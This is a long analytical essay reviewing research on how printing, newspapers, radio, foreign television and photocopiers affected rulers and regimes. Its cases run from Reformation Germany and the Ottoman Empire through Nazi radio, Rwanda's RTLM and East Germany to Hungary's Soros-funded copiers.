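These territories later developed different governments. Denmark's king became an absolute monarch in 1660, and after 1653 the rulers of Brandenburg stopped calling full meetings of their estates, the assembly that approved taxes. Württemberg's estates survived into the nineteenth century. All three states had a council or assembly before Luther, so the sequencing thesis alone cannot explain why only Württemberg's lasted. The northern Netherlands, where Protestantism was also strong, rebelled against Spain and became a republic. Printing and Protestantism were thus compatible with both absolute monarchy and republican government.

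Cantoni and colleagues measure the effects of the Reformation, only some of which can be due to printing. Princes had quarrelled with the Church over land and taxes for centuries, and some Catholic rulers also gained from its weakness. Rulers used the press directly, too. Rubin notes that the emperor Maximilian I printed propaganda for his policies before the Reformation. Many early printers went out of business after printing too many copies of the same texts. According to *Print and the Reformation*, the publishers who survived depended more and more on the Church and the state as customers.

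### Why the Ottomans printed late

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) reports that Ottoman rulers adopted new military technology quickly but waited almost three centuries to approve printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script. They must have known about printing, because Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Hebrew in Istanbul by 1493, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. In 1727, İbrahim Müteferrika, an Ottoman official, finally received permission to print books in Turkish, except religious ones.

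*The political economy of mass printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012), the published version of the study, argues that the Ottoman sultans delayed mass printing because it threatened the authority of the religious scholars who gave them legitimacy. People who regard a ruler as legitimate pay their taxes with less coercion, so printing indirectly threatened the sultan's net revenue. The sultans approved it in the eighteenth century, after they had found other sources of legitimacy. The scholars' support did matter to a sultan's rule. For example, when soldiers deposed Sultan Ibrahim in 1648, the empire's chief religious jurist provided the legal ruling that justified it.

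Coşgel and colleagues argue that European rulers had less to protect, because their own bargain with the Church had broken down more than a century before Gutenberg. This does not fit well with the account by Cantoni and colleagues, in which German princes were still giving the Church a great deal in return for its endorsement in 1517. In both accounts, though, European rulers relied on religious endorsement less than Muslim rulers did, which may be enough to explain why few rulers in Europe tried to ban printing altogether.

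No surviving decree supports the claim, found in many histories, that two Ottoman sultans banned printing, Bayezid II in 1485 and Selim I in 1515. The story comes from European writers, and the historian Kathryn Schwartz questions it in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017). In 1588 Sultan Murad III protected merchants who were importing Arabic-script books from Italy.

If there was no ban, weak demand may explain much of the delay. The empire had an established trade in manuscripts, and Arabic script, whose letters join and change shape, was expensive to set in type. Müteferrika published only 17 titles between 1729 and 1742, which suggests that demand for printed books was low. But the legitimacy theory would predict the exclusion of religious books in 1727. Both explanations could be true, since people would be less likely to invest in a press if they expected few buyers or an unfriendly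 government.

The scarcity of printed books did not keep individual sultans safe either. Soldiers deposed several of them in the seventeenth century without relying on pamphlets, although the dynasty survived until 1922. The scarcity may, however, have hurt the economy. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* reports that Ottoman lands had a much lower density of presses by 1700, and argues that the delay held back education long afterwards. This is an early form of the dictator's dilemma if the sultans chose to restrict printing, but not if the main obstacle was a lack of demand.

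### Missionaries, presses and later democracy

In *The Missionary Roots of Liberal Democracy* (2012), the sociologist Robert Woodberry links printing to modern democracy through Protestant missionaries. He argues that "conversionary" Protestants, those who actively tried to convert others, prepared the way for stable democracy in much of the world. They wanted everyone to read the Bible in their own language, so they opened schools and printed on a large scale. At Serampore in Bengal, three British missionaries and their staff printed about 212,000 books in 40 languages between 1800 and 1832.

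In Woodberry's account, competition mattered, as it had in Germany. Many Asian elites had long known about printing but made little use of it until missionaries began to print in large quantities to win converts. Hindu, Muslim and Buddhist leaders then set up their own presses to reply. Newspapers and voluntary associations followed, and people who had learned to organise for or against the missions could use the same skills against a colonial government.

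Woodberry compared countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Those with more Protestant missionary activity in the past were more democratic in the second half of the twentieth century, and this activity accounted for about half of the variation in democracy between countries. The result held after adjusting for dozens of other factors, including climate and colonial history.

But missionaries chose where to go, and colonial governments chose whom to admit. If missionaries went to places that were already healthier, more open or better connected, those advantages could explain the later democracy. Woodberry tried to correct for this statistically, but a comparison between countries offers no chance event as clear-cut as a printer's death.

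In *Conversionary Protestants Do Not Cause Democracy* (2021), Elena Nikolova and Jakub Polansky replaced Woodberry's measure of democracy with 26 others, averaged over a longer period, and found no significant relationship between Protestant missions and democracy. This seriously weakens the general claim, because a relationship strong enough to explain half of the differences between countries should not depend so much on how and when researchers measure democracy.

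It is weaker evidence about the presses, because missionaries brought schools, hospitals, churches and newspapers together, and a count of missionaries cannot separate their effects. Presses may have helped democratic movements in some colonies even if missions did not make countries more democratic on average. Woodberry's correlation could also be sound but owe more to schools than to printing.

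### Newspapers and voters in the United States

Evidence from the United States is more precise, but it comes from a country that already held competitive elections. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (2011), by Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson, examines the opening and closing of daily newspapers, focusing on 1869 to 1928, before radio and television competed for the same audience. Many of these newspapers openly supported the Republicans or the Democrats.

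The study uses the timing of newspaper openings and closings to estimate their effect on turnout. If turnout in a county jumps between two elections just as a newspaper opens, while similar counties show no jump, the newspaper is the likely cause. Slow changes such as population growth would have affected turnout in earlier elections as well. Simply comparing places with many and few papers would be misleading, because a growing town is likely to attract both newspapers and new voters.

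One additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points on average. The first paper in a market raised it by about 1 point, and a second or third added much less. Partisan newspapers had no detectable effect on the parties' vote shares, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out even moderate effects. Newspapers also had no clear effect, in general, on support for incumbents.

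This differs from Reformation Germany, where additional printers made a large difference. One possible reason is that readers can learn from any newspaper that an election is coming and who is standing, so a second adds little. Attacking the authorities is riskier, so a second printer matters more when the first depends on the city council. The lack of an effect on vote shares also suggests that partisan media don't necessarily persuade many people. Readers could choose a paper that already agreed with them, a choice they would not have under a state broadcasting monopoly.

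The party in power might still have captured the press. American state governments could reward friendly newspapers with printing contracts and jobs, much as German councils had rewarded their city printers. *Do Newspapers Serve the State?* (2015), by Gentzkow, Shapiro, Sinkinson and Nathan Petek, again covers 1869 to 1928. It tests whether a change in the party controlling a state affected the number, circulation, prices or content of Republican and Democratic papers. It also compares states where a party narrowly won the governorship with states where it narrowly lost, since chance decides many very close elections.

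Neither method found that the party in power shifted the balance of the press, and the estimates rule out even modest effects. Income from readers and advertisers may have freed papers from needing the governor, but it cannot fully explain the result, because the study found little influence even where commercial pressures were weak. Regular changes of government may also have discouraged papers from relying on one party's favours, which they could lose at the next election.

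The exception was the South during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when federal troops protected the voting rights of former slaves. Republican state governments there funded Republican newspapers, which opposed the old elite and had few other sources of income. When the Democrats returned to power, this funding ended and many of the papers closed, leaving much of the region with a one-party press.

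Private newspapers could also help destroy democracy. In 1898 Josephus Daniels, publisher of the *News & Observer* in Raleigh, North Carolina, used the paper to campaign for white supremacy. That November an armed white mob in Wilmington burned the offices of the Black-owned *Daily Record*, killed Black residents and forced the elected city government to resign. Two years later the state's voters approved a constitutional amendment that took the vote from most Black citizens.

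## Radio in Germany, Rwanda and occupied Italy

Governments could control radio more easily than newspapers, because a few transmitters could reach a whole country and whoever ran them decided what listeners heard. Germany in the early 1930s is an unusually good place to study the consequences of this control, because its stations campaigned against the Nazis for more than three years and then switched almost overnight to campaigning for them.

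### A medium in the government's hands

In 1923 and 1924, under the democratic Weimar Republic, the German state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasting companies. A regulation of 1926 banned political content, so listeners heard concerts, plays, lectures, sport and the weather. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against paying reparations for the First World War. Ministers went on air to oppose it, and from then on the stations carried more and more political news and speeches that favoured the government.

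The Nazis and the Communists got no airtime in the election campaign of 1930. When Hitler ran for president in the spring of 1932, only the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, could campaign on the radio. The Nazis gave three radio talks that summer, when the new chancellor, Franz von Papen, was seeking closer ties with them. They gave none in the run-up to the November election. Papen's government also put the regional broadcasting companies under the Interior Ministry and ordered every station to broadcast a daily "Government Hour".

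On 30 January 1933 Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor, and the Nazis took over the stations.

| Election campaign | Radio appearances by Nazis | Radio appearances by others in the government |
|---|---|---|
| July 1932 | 3 | 16 |
| November 1932 | 0 | 17 |
| March 1933 | 28 | 12 |

Hitler had never spoken on the radio until the five weeks before the March 1933 election. He then spoke 16 times, while every party outside his coalition lost access to radio.

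### One audience, two opposite effects

These figures come from *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015), which uses the changes in broadcast content in 1929 and 1933 to measure radio's effect on the Nazi vote in more than 900 districts.

To estimate who could listen, they first used the location and power of each transmitter to calculate its signal strength in every district. They compared signal strength with the share of households that paid the monthly radio fee, which is known for April 1931, 1932 and 1933. A stronger signal increased subscriptions only until reception was good. They used this relationship to predict each district's subscription rate. The prediction is more useful than the actual rate because people who choose to buy a radio may also differ in their politics.

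Much of Germany is flat, so hills provide less of a natural experiment there than in more mountainous countries. Signal strength depends largely on distance from a transmitter, and the transmitters were near big cities. Adena and colleagues therefore compared districts within the same region and adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large city, religion, occupations, unemployment and earlier voting.

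This adjustment might have missed something, but the changes in radio content provide a further check. Reception had no clear relationship with the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was apolitical. In districts with good reception, the vote then grew more slowly in 1930 and faster in March 1933. If those districts had simply been less friendly to the Nazis, they should have voted that way in both 1928 and March 1933. The reversal between 1930 and 1933 also appears when the researchers hold signal strength fixed at its level in any one year, so the spread of new transmitters cannot explain it.

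For something other than radio to explain the results, its effect would have to change direction at the same times. Repression is the most plausible alternative for 1933, since the new government arrested Communist leaders and Nazis attacked Social Democratic meetings during the same weeks. If this repression was more thorough in places with good reception, it would account for some of the effect attributed to radio.

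To estimate what would have happened without radio, Adena and colleagues set the predicted subscription rate to zero. In 1930, each additional percentage point of subscribing households reduced the growth of the Nazi vote by 0.217 points. The average district had a predicted rate of 18.76 per cent, so radio reduced the Nazi vote by about 4.1 points (0.217 × 18.76). Without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 per cent. By the same calculation, radio added about 2.9 points (0.128 × 22.83) in March 1933, so without radio from January the Nazis would have won 41.0 per cent instead of 43.9.

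Both figures are extrapolations, because even the district with the fewest subscriptions in 1931 had between four and five per 100 households. The 1933 figure measures a change since November 1932, when broadcasts were still anti-Nazi, so it may combine the effect of ending those broadcasts with the effect of the pro-Nazi ones that replaced them. Switching off every transmitter in January would also have ended the anti-Nazi broadcasts, so it might have reduced the Nazi vote share by less than 2.9 points.

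Effects of this size could still have mattered. In 1930 the Social Democrats came first with 24.5 per cent. Without radio, the Nazis would have been only about two points behind, in a stronger position to bargain over the choice of chancellor. In March 1933 Hitler's nationalist coalition partner won about 8 per cent, so the coalition could have lost its majority with 2.9 points less. But the Enabling Act, which let Hitler rule by decree, needed a two-thirds majority in parliament, so he depended on other parties anyway.

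Adena and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate, the share of the audience that changed its behaviour because of the broadcasts. Assuming four voters listened to each registered set, the rate was 36.8 per cent for the message not to vote for extremists in 1930 and 9.8 per cent for the message to vote Nazi in 1933. The difference does not show that democrats made better propaganda, because the Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it, because they can stay at home.

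### How much the Nazis owed to radio

In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without the radio. Some historians agree that propaganda was important, while others think it added little to the other causes of Hitler's rise. Adena and colleagues quote one sceptic, Zimmermann, who argued in 2006 that Goebbels's boasts had misled later historians into believing his methods worked.

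Zimmermann is right about how the Nazis reached office. Their share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37.3 per cent in July 1932, while radio was working against them and they had almost no access to it. Hitler became chancellor through negotiations between Hindenburg and Papen, after the Nazi vote fell to 33.1 per cent. Even in March 1933, the Nazis would have won most of their votes without radio. The estimates contradict only the stronger claim that radio made no difference once the Nazis controlled it.

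Adena and colleagues conclude that keeping extremists off the air can help protect a fragile democracy. The German evidence supports this only while democrats remain in office. The Weimar governments had made radio a political instrument and barred their most dangerous opponents from it, but they had no safeguard if those opponents came to power. By placing the stations under a ministry in 1932, they also made it easier for the next chancellor to take them over. Having nine regional companies did not give the protection Edmond's model describes, because a single appointment gave Hitler the main means of controlling all of them. The Nazis did not have complete control until the autumn.

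It is hard to know whether an independent broadcaster open to every party would have done better. It might have denied Hitler his monopoly on radio in 1933, but it would also have given him a national audience several years earlier.

### Joining, denouncing and backlash

Votes stopped being a useful measure of opinion once the Nazis banned the other parties, so Adena and colleagues looked at other behaviour. In 1932, districts with better reception did not produce more new Nazi party members. Between February and May 1933 they did, and Adena and colleagues attribute 58 per cent of new members in those months to radio. Membership figures cannot distinguish people who came to believe in the party from people who learned from the radio that it was now in charge and that joining would help their careers.

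Anti-Jewish propaganda on the radio was fairly rare in 1933 and 1934, and became constant from the beginning of 1939. To study its effects, the researchers compared cities by their signal strength in 1937. For each city, they counted the antisemitic letters sent to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper, between 1935 and 1938, and the Jews deported up to 1942. They treated these deportations as a sign of local hostility because most of the secret police's cases against Jews began with a denunciation by a neighbour. After 1942, deportation was systematic and no longer depended on local attitudes.

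A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength raised deportations by 21 per cent, from an average of 11.7 people per city, and letters by 22 per cent, from an average of 1.76. A stronger signal had no clear effect on synagogue attacks in the November 1938 pogrom, perhaps because party officials organised most of them.

Among cities where Jews had lived in the fourteenth century, the effect of radio depended strongly on whether the city had seen pogroms during the Black Death. In cities with pogroms, the effect was between 2.6 and 3.8 times as large as in the average city. In those without, a signal one standard deviation stronger instead reduced deportations by 28 per cent and letters by 45 per cent.

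Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the propaganda was false thought worse of the government that broadcast it, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews. They take this backlash as evidence of persuasion. If the broadcasts had only told people that they could attack Jews without punishment, those who did not want to would have had no reason to change their behaviour. A radio station sent the same message to the people it convinced and the people it repelled, whereas a chatbot can adjust its argument to each user.

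This evidence is weaker than the study's evidence on elections, because it compares different cities at one time and can't show whether the effect changed when the content of broadcasts did. Medieval pogroms are also a distant measure of what people believed in the 1930s. But radio also had larger effects in cities that had voted more heavily for a far-right party in 1924, which suggests that earlier attitudes mattered.

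The backlash did not endanger the regime. Once deportation became systematic, the government no longer needed neighbours to denounce anyone.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Rwanda provides a clearer natural experiment because hills blocked radio reception in many villages. It also shows the effects of radio when the people controlling it want listeners to kill.

In 1994 most Rwandans were Hutu, and about one in ten was Tutsi. A mainly Tutsi rebel army had been fighting the Hutu-dominated government since 1990. On 6 April unknown attackers shot down the president's plane, and Hutu extremists took over the state. Over the next hundred days soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed between 500,000 and a million people, most of them Tutsi. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that Hutu hardliners had launched the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi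 and described them as cockroaches. It told Hutu listeners that nobody would punish them for killing or looting, and that those who refused to take part were accomplices of the enemy.

In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) calculated how much of each of 1,065 villages could receive RTLM from its two transmitters, one on Mount Muhe in the north-west and one in the capital, Kigali. The study compares villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and adjusts for altitude and distance to the nearest transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depend mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal.

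The study measures participation using the records of the local courts that tried the killers. These courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mainly as members of militias, and about 433,000 for acting as individuals. A village with full reception had 62 to 69 per cent more people prosecuted than one with no reception.

Reception in one village also increased militia violence, but not individual violence, in others up to 10 kilometres away. Adding the effects together, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants to RTLM, or 9.9 per cent of the total. The share was 29 per cent for militia violence, and most of that came from effects on neighbouring villages.

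Court records could make RTLM's effect look too small, because fewer witnesses could testify where killers left fewer Tutsi alive. They could also make it look too large if people with better access to radio after the war heard more about the trials and brought more cases. The study tested for this second bias using reception of Radio Rwanda, the state station, which was much less extreme in 1994 and carried the new government's message afterwards. Radio Rwanda reception had no clear effect on prosecutions. A household survey also found that mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children, especially sons, as one would expect if the station had increased the killing.

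The broadcasts had less effect where more people had been to primary school or could read, possibly because people there could also get news from independent newspapers. The broadcasts also had less effect on individual violence where Tutsi made up a larger share of the population, which may have made attacks seem riskier.

The estimate of 51,000 is a count of participants. Yanagizawa-Drott also suggests a figure of about 50,000 deaths, assuming that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, but calls this speculative. The calculation also assumes that the organisers would not have found another way to recruit people if RTLM had been off the air.

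### Straus's objections

The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier challenged the popular idea that radio drove the genocide. Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, summarises research published in 2007 and makes four main objections:

- **Range.** The killing was national, but RTLM probably could not reach much of the country.
- **Timing of the violence.** Straus tried four possible maps of RTLM's range, and none matched the order in which violence began in different regions.
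- **Content.** Most of the killing was over by early May, while the surviving transcripts become consistently extreme only later. But only four of the 34 transcripts definitely come from the first month, and 11 have no date.
- **What the killers said.** Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons in 2002. About 85 per cent of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person.

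Straus concluded that radio had "marginal and conditional effects". It mobilised a few leaders and showed people who was in power, while recruitment happened face to face.

The village study at least partly answers the objection about range. RTLM's gaps in coverage make the comparison possible, and the effect on neighbouring villages explains how a station could cause violence where nobody could hear it. Straus also cited a technician who testified that the Mount Muhe transmitter was weaker than the one in Kigali, whereas the Rwandan government data that Yanagizawa-Drott used make it ten times as powerful.

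The objection about timing is harder to answer, because the study counts participants over the whole genocide and cannot show whether people joined after a particular broadcast. It also measures where people could hear RTLM, and there are no figures on who listened. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, describes a later critique that uses qualitative evidence to question whether the broadcasts contributed meaningfully to the genocide.

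On the main question, though, the two accounts are closer than they first appear. If RTLM inspired a militia leader who then recruited men in the next village, those men could truthfully tell Straus that radio had not led them to kill, and the village study would still count them among RTLM's effects. Both accounts also attribute most of the violence to causes other than radio. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a blog post about an early draft of the village study, adds that an average effect across villages cannot disprove Straus's argument that broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Straus still held this view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), published after the village study.

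Even if RTLM's broadcasts explain only a small part of the genocide, they could still have influenced tens of thousands of killers. Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the United Nations peacekeepers, asked other countries to jam the station during the genocide. The US Department of Defense estimated that jamming would cost about $4 million. American officials decided against it, and opponents of jamming cited Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech.

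RTLM did not save the government it served. The rebels defeated the Rwandan army and took power in July 1994.

### The BBC in occupied Italy

Radio could also help people fight a dictatorship if the transmitter was beyond the regime's reach. After the Allies landed in southern Italy in 1943, German troops occupied the rest of the country with the help of Italian fascists. Partisans fought them in small brigades that had trouble coordinating. The BBC's Italian service, known as Radio Londra, broadcast for more than four hours a day. After the news it often read out apparently meaningless phrases, which were messages telling particular groups about such things as parachute drops, coming air raids and troop movements.

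In *War of the Waves*, Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020) used sunspots as a natural experiment. The BBC's signals reached Italy from Britain by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Sunspots change how well this layer reflects radio waves, and the effect on reception varies with the season and the distance from the transmitter. Reception could therefore improve in one Italian town and worsen in another during the same month, for reasons unrelated to the war. The researchers compared each municipality with itself in other months, after removing nationwide changes.

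No records show how active the partisans were in each place and month, so the study counts violent acts by German and fascist forces in response to resistance. A signal one standard deviation stronger increased these acts by almost three times the monthly average. The effect is large, but the measure is indirect. A brigade that blew up a bridge without provoking reprisals would not appear in the data, and an increase in reprisals could partly reflect harsher commanders.

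Several findings suggest that the BBC helped partisans coordinate and did little to persuade other Italians. The effect depended on reception in the same month, with no sign of lasting influence from earlier broadcasts. It was stronger shortly before the Allies liberated a nearby city, when attacks helped the Allies most, and weaker while the Allies were bombing fixed targets, probably because the BBC had warned partisans to stay away. Fascist radio and the Allied stations in southern Italy, which mainly broadcast propaganda, had no detectable effect. Places with better BBC reception during the war did not vote differently in 1946, although Gagliarducci and colleagues consider this comparison less reliable.

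The partisans, unlike the people in Granovetter's crowd, had already decided to fight and only needed to know when and where. Much of the coordination came from London, in messages that only people who knew the code could use.

The fascist government tried to keep Italians from listening to the BBC. In 1940 it set aside 60 million lire for jamming stations, and from 1941 anyone caught listening faced two months in prison, a fine of 1,000 lire and the loss of the radio. Many people listened anyway, often in groups. In late 1943, after taking Sicily, the Allies surveyed people there, and 61 per cent of respondents said they had listened to the BBC, on average 18 times a month. Respondents may have exaggerated to please the new authorities, but the fascist police also complained about how far the BBC's broadcasts had spread.

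Foreign radio could not have freed Italy without the Allied armies. Its measured effect depended on armed groups that could act on what they heard, and viewers of Western television in East Germany had no such groups.

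## Foreign television and photocopiers in the Communist bloc

In the 1980s some Western politicians hoped that information technology would weaken the Communist governments of Eastern Europe without military force. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, made the case in a 1986 speech in Paris, *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*. He said that Communist leaders faced an "agonizing choice" between granting the freedoms that technological progress required and falling even further behind the West. This became the classic statement of the dictator's dilemma.

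Shultz expected science to depend increasingly on large databases, which researchers cannot use well if the state rations access. But the machines that gave access would also weaken the state's control over what people read, watched and heard. People in Moscow were already paying up to 300 rubles, about $450, for smuggled Western videotapes.

The argument assumes that an economy can profit from the new machines only if ordinary people can use them freely, and that people who use them freely become harder to rule. Shultz was fairly cautious about both assumptions. He promised only "a glimmer of hope", and he described China, which was opening its economy, as a test. Researchers have since tested the dilemma with data on internet access in many countries. For the 1980s, the best evidence is about whether foreign television and photocopiers made people harder to rule.

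### How Hungary guarded its copiers

Shultz noted that most closed societies kept their photocopiers locked up. Hungary was one of the more relaxed Communist states, but its rules were still strict. According to the Hungarian weekly HVG, ordinary citizens in the early 1980s had access to fewer than a dozen photocopiers, all in the national libraries. They could copy only items from the library's own collection, and they needed the director's permission to make more than ten copies at a time. Staff examined the material, and then the machine's operator examined it again. Fleck (2024) reports in *Essays in Applied Economics* that even an approved order could take weeks.

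In 1984 a ministerial directive put photocopiers under the same rules as printing presses. It made company directors responsible for storing them securely and allowed the police to inspect them. These rules held back researchers as well as dissidents. When the director of the Library of Parliament tried to get one modern copier for each of the larger libraries, an Interior Ministry official reprimanded him and reminded him of the risks to state security.

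Dissidents relied on samizdat, texts that they copied and circulated illegally. The best-known Hungarian samizdat journal, *Beszélő*, began in 1981 on a stencil machine. According to Takács (2025), 1,500 copies of the first issue were printed and later issues averaged 2,000 to 2,500, mostly for intellectuals.

### The valley of the clueless

East Germany could not keep out West German television in the same way, because powerful transmitters along the border and in West Berlin reached most of the country. After the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, youth squads tore down hundreds of roof aerials that pointed west, but the campaign was so unpopular that the authorities soon gave it up. By the 1980s, 85 to 90 per cent of East Germans regularly watched West German channels.

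Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found that these broadcasts increased support for the regime. Many scholars had assumed that they undermined it, since viewers could see how much better their neighbours lived. The study used a natural experiment in the south-eastern district of Dresden, which other East Germans called the valley of the clueless because hills and distance blocked the signal for most residents.

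East Germany's state-run Central Institute for Youth Research surveyed 3,564 people in eight districts between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. Most were teenagers and young adults. They filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and put them in a sealed box, and the results stayed secret until after German reunification. In the Dresden district, 64 per cent said they never watched West German television, compared with only 2 per cent in the other districts.

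Viewers and non-viewers supported the regime almost equally, but people who disliked the regime may have tried harder to watch, so that comparison is misleading. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared districts and divided the gap in support by the gap in viewing, as Rubin did with distance from Mainz. About 98 per cent of respondents outside Dresden watched at least occasionally, compared with about 32 per cent in Dresden. Respondents outside Dresden also scored about 0.14 points higher on a four-point scale of attachment to East Germany. Dividing 0.14 by the 0.66 gap in viewing gives an effect of roughly 0.2 points.

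After adjusting for age, sex and parents' occupations, Kern and Hainmueller estimated that West German television raised attachment to East Germany by 0.26 points. They estimated that it also raised belief in Marxism-Leninism and agreement with how the state used its power by about 0.2 points each. They describe these effects as an increase in support of 11 to 15 per cent.

The gap is unlikely to have arisen because Dresden was poorer or more rebellious than other districts. Its housing, health care and pollution were unremarkable, and in the elections of 1946, before television, the Communist-led party won about as much of the vote there as elsewhere. Few people can have moved for better reception, since the average East German moved to another county only once in 64 years. A survey from 1984 gave similar results, even when Kern and Hainmueller replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a north-eastern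 town that also had poor reception.

The survey only weakly supports the explanation that West German programmes about crime, drugs and unemployment persuaded viewers that capitalism was no better. Television lowered attachment to West Germany by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale, which could be due to chance. Its effect on satisfaction with leisure was much clearer, an increase of about 0.40 points. Kern and Hainmueller conclude that entertainment was the main reason, because a few hours of Western films and shows each evening made life under Communism easier to bear.

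Survey answers in a dictatorship may reflect fear as well as opinion, so the study also used applications to emigrate, which people could lose their jobs or be prosecuted for submitting. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average for the eight districts. Among the 16 counties compared within the district, those without reception had 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents a year between 1985 and 1988, while those with at least partial reception had 2.82. Television was not the only influence, since East Berlin had excellent reception but the second-highest rate of the eight districts.

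Officials noticed the effect too. Residents of the town of Weissenberg had illegally put up a satellite dish, and the mayor and local party officials asked the authorities to leave it alone. They reported that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. They may have exaggerated to save the dish, but the government received other, similar reports. In August 1988 the Politburo, the party's highest committee, lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes, so it apparently no longer saw a dilemma, at least over television.

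### Television during the revolution

A few months after the survey ended, protests spread across East Germany. State media first ignored them and then blamed a few "antisocial thugs". Many scholars thought West German television had helped people coordinate by showing them that others were already protesting.

*A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television* (Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, 2015) tested this with data on 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990. The data came largely from police and secret police records, so they did not depend on which protests journalists chose to cover. After adjusting for more than 20 county characteristics, the study found that counties with reception were no more likely to have protests than counties without it. Allowing the effect to differ before and after the fall of the Wall did not change the result. Kern had reached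 the same conclusion in an earlier study, summarised in The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011). Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern wrote in Good Authority that the result made them wary of broad claims that communication technology helps people rise against dictators.

A comparison of counties cannot detect an effect that television had on the whole country, though, and the opening of the Berlin Wall may have been such an effect. On 9 November 1989, a member of the Politburo announced new travel rules. Dieter Buhl's *Window to the West* describes how West German television interpreted the rules on the evening news and East Berliners began to flock to the Wall. At one checkpoint, guards held back an increasingly angry crowd of thousands. Even if the news drew that crowd, the county data would not show it, because the border opened for people in Dresden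 as well.

The effect of television may also have depended on what was in the news. *Sometimes Less Is More* (2019) uses another series of East German surveys and finds that the state's disinformation in 1989 backfired among people who could check it against West German television. This is compatible with Kern and Hainmueller's result, because their survey ended before the crisis began. In quiet times people could watch mainly for entertainment, much as many Chinese students later ignored uncensored news they could easily read. By the autumn, viewers could see from the same channels that their government was lying.

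Personal contact with West Germans may have done more than television to encourage protest. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make it easier for them to visit, but kept tighter restrictions in some districts than in others. Stegmann (2018) used these differences as a natural experiment and found that the more open districts received more visitors and later had more protests. Unlike a broadcast, visitors could answer questions and listen to complaints.

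West German television did change some of its East German viewers' preferences. In *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, Bursztyn and Cantoni (2016) examined what East Germans bought after reunification in 1990, when Western goods arrived in their shops. In 1993, households in areas that had received West German television spent about as much in total as households in areas without it. But they spent more on the kinds of goods it had advertised, by 1.5 per cent for each additional minute of daily advertising in the 1980s. By 1998 this difference had disappeared.

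West German television may have affected some attitudes for longer than it affected shopping habits. Sven Hartmann's dissertation, which uses the same gaps in reception, links it to greater concern about pollution and a lasting reduction in hostility towards foreigners. Evidently, people who watched mainly for entertainment could still learn from what they saw.

### Four hundred photocopiers

Hungary relaxed its control of photocopiers largely because it needed money. In 1984 the government let George Soros, a Hungarian-born American investor, set up a foundation under the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. *George Soros and the Fall of Communism in Europe* (Open Society Foundations, 2019) links this permission to the country's economic trouble. From 1985 the foundation imported photocopiers and sold them at a discount to libraries, universities, hospitals and other institutions. By 1989 it had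 distributed 437, including 241 in Budapest.

*The Xerox Effect* (Muço and Fleck, 2024) tests whether these machines helped to end the dictatorship by comparing places that received a copier with places that did not. It reports that people in places that received one were more supportive of democratic values, more likely to vote and more likely to start businesses. It also finds effects in neighbouring areas. The version in Fleck's thesis uses the vote in a November 1989 referendum on the details of the transition to measure democratic values, and the free elections of 1990 to measure turnout.

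The main difficulty is that the two groups were very different before the first copier arrived. Outside Budapest, the thesis compares 73 municipalities that received one with 2,146 that did not:

| Before the programme | With a copier | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average population, 1980 | 41,470 | 2,330 |
| Share working in agriculture, 1980 | 13 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Share with a hospital | 81 per cent | 4 per cent |
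| Communist vote, 1945 | 15.6 per cent | 13.9 per cent |

The similar Communist vote is reassuring, but it dates from forty years earlier. When Fleck adjusts for such differences in an ordinary regression, copiers have no clear effect on the 1989 referendum or on turnout in 1990. The Communist party's successors did 2.5 percentage points better in places with copiers.

The favourable results come from other methods, including one that matches places with copiers to similar places without them. These methods could be more reliable if the ordinary regression leaves out something important about the places that received machines. But good matches are probably scarce when the groups differ so much. A result that depends this heavily on the method is also weak evidence.

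We also know too little about who received the machines. According to HVG, only 113 of the 376 institutions that applied in 1985 succeeded, but the thesis suggests that the foundation approved most applications in its first years. From 1987 it often gave machines to civil and political organisations, which may have been concentrated in places that were already politically active. Unsuccessful applicants could buy a copier from the state's import agency at double the price, so some places counted as having no copier may have had one.

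Even a reliable effect on these votes would not show that copiers helped to bring down the regime, because Hungary had already declared itself a democratic republic in October 1989, a month before the referendum. Of the four proposals then put to voters, the one to elect the president after the first free parliamentary elections passed with 50.1 per cent, and the other three each won about 95 per cent.

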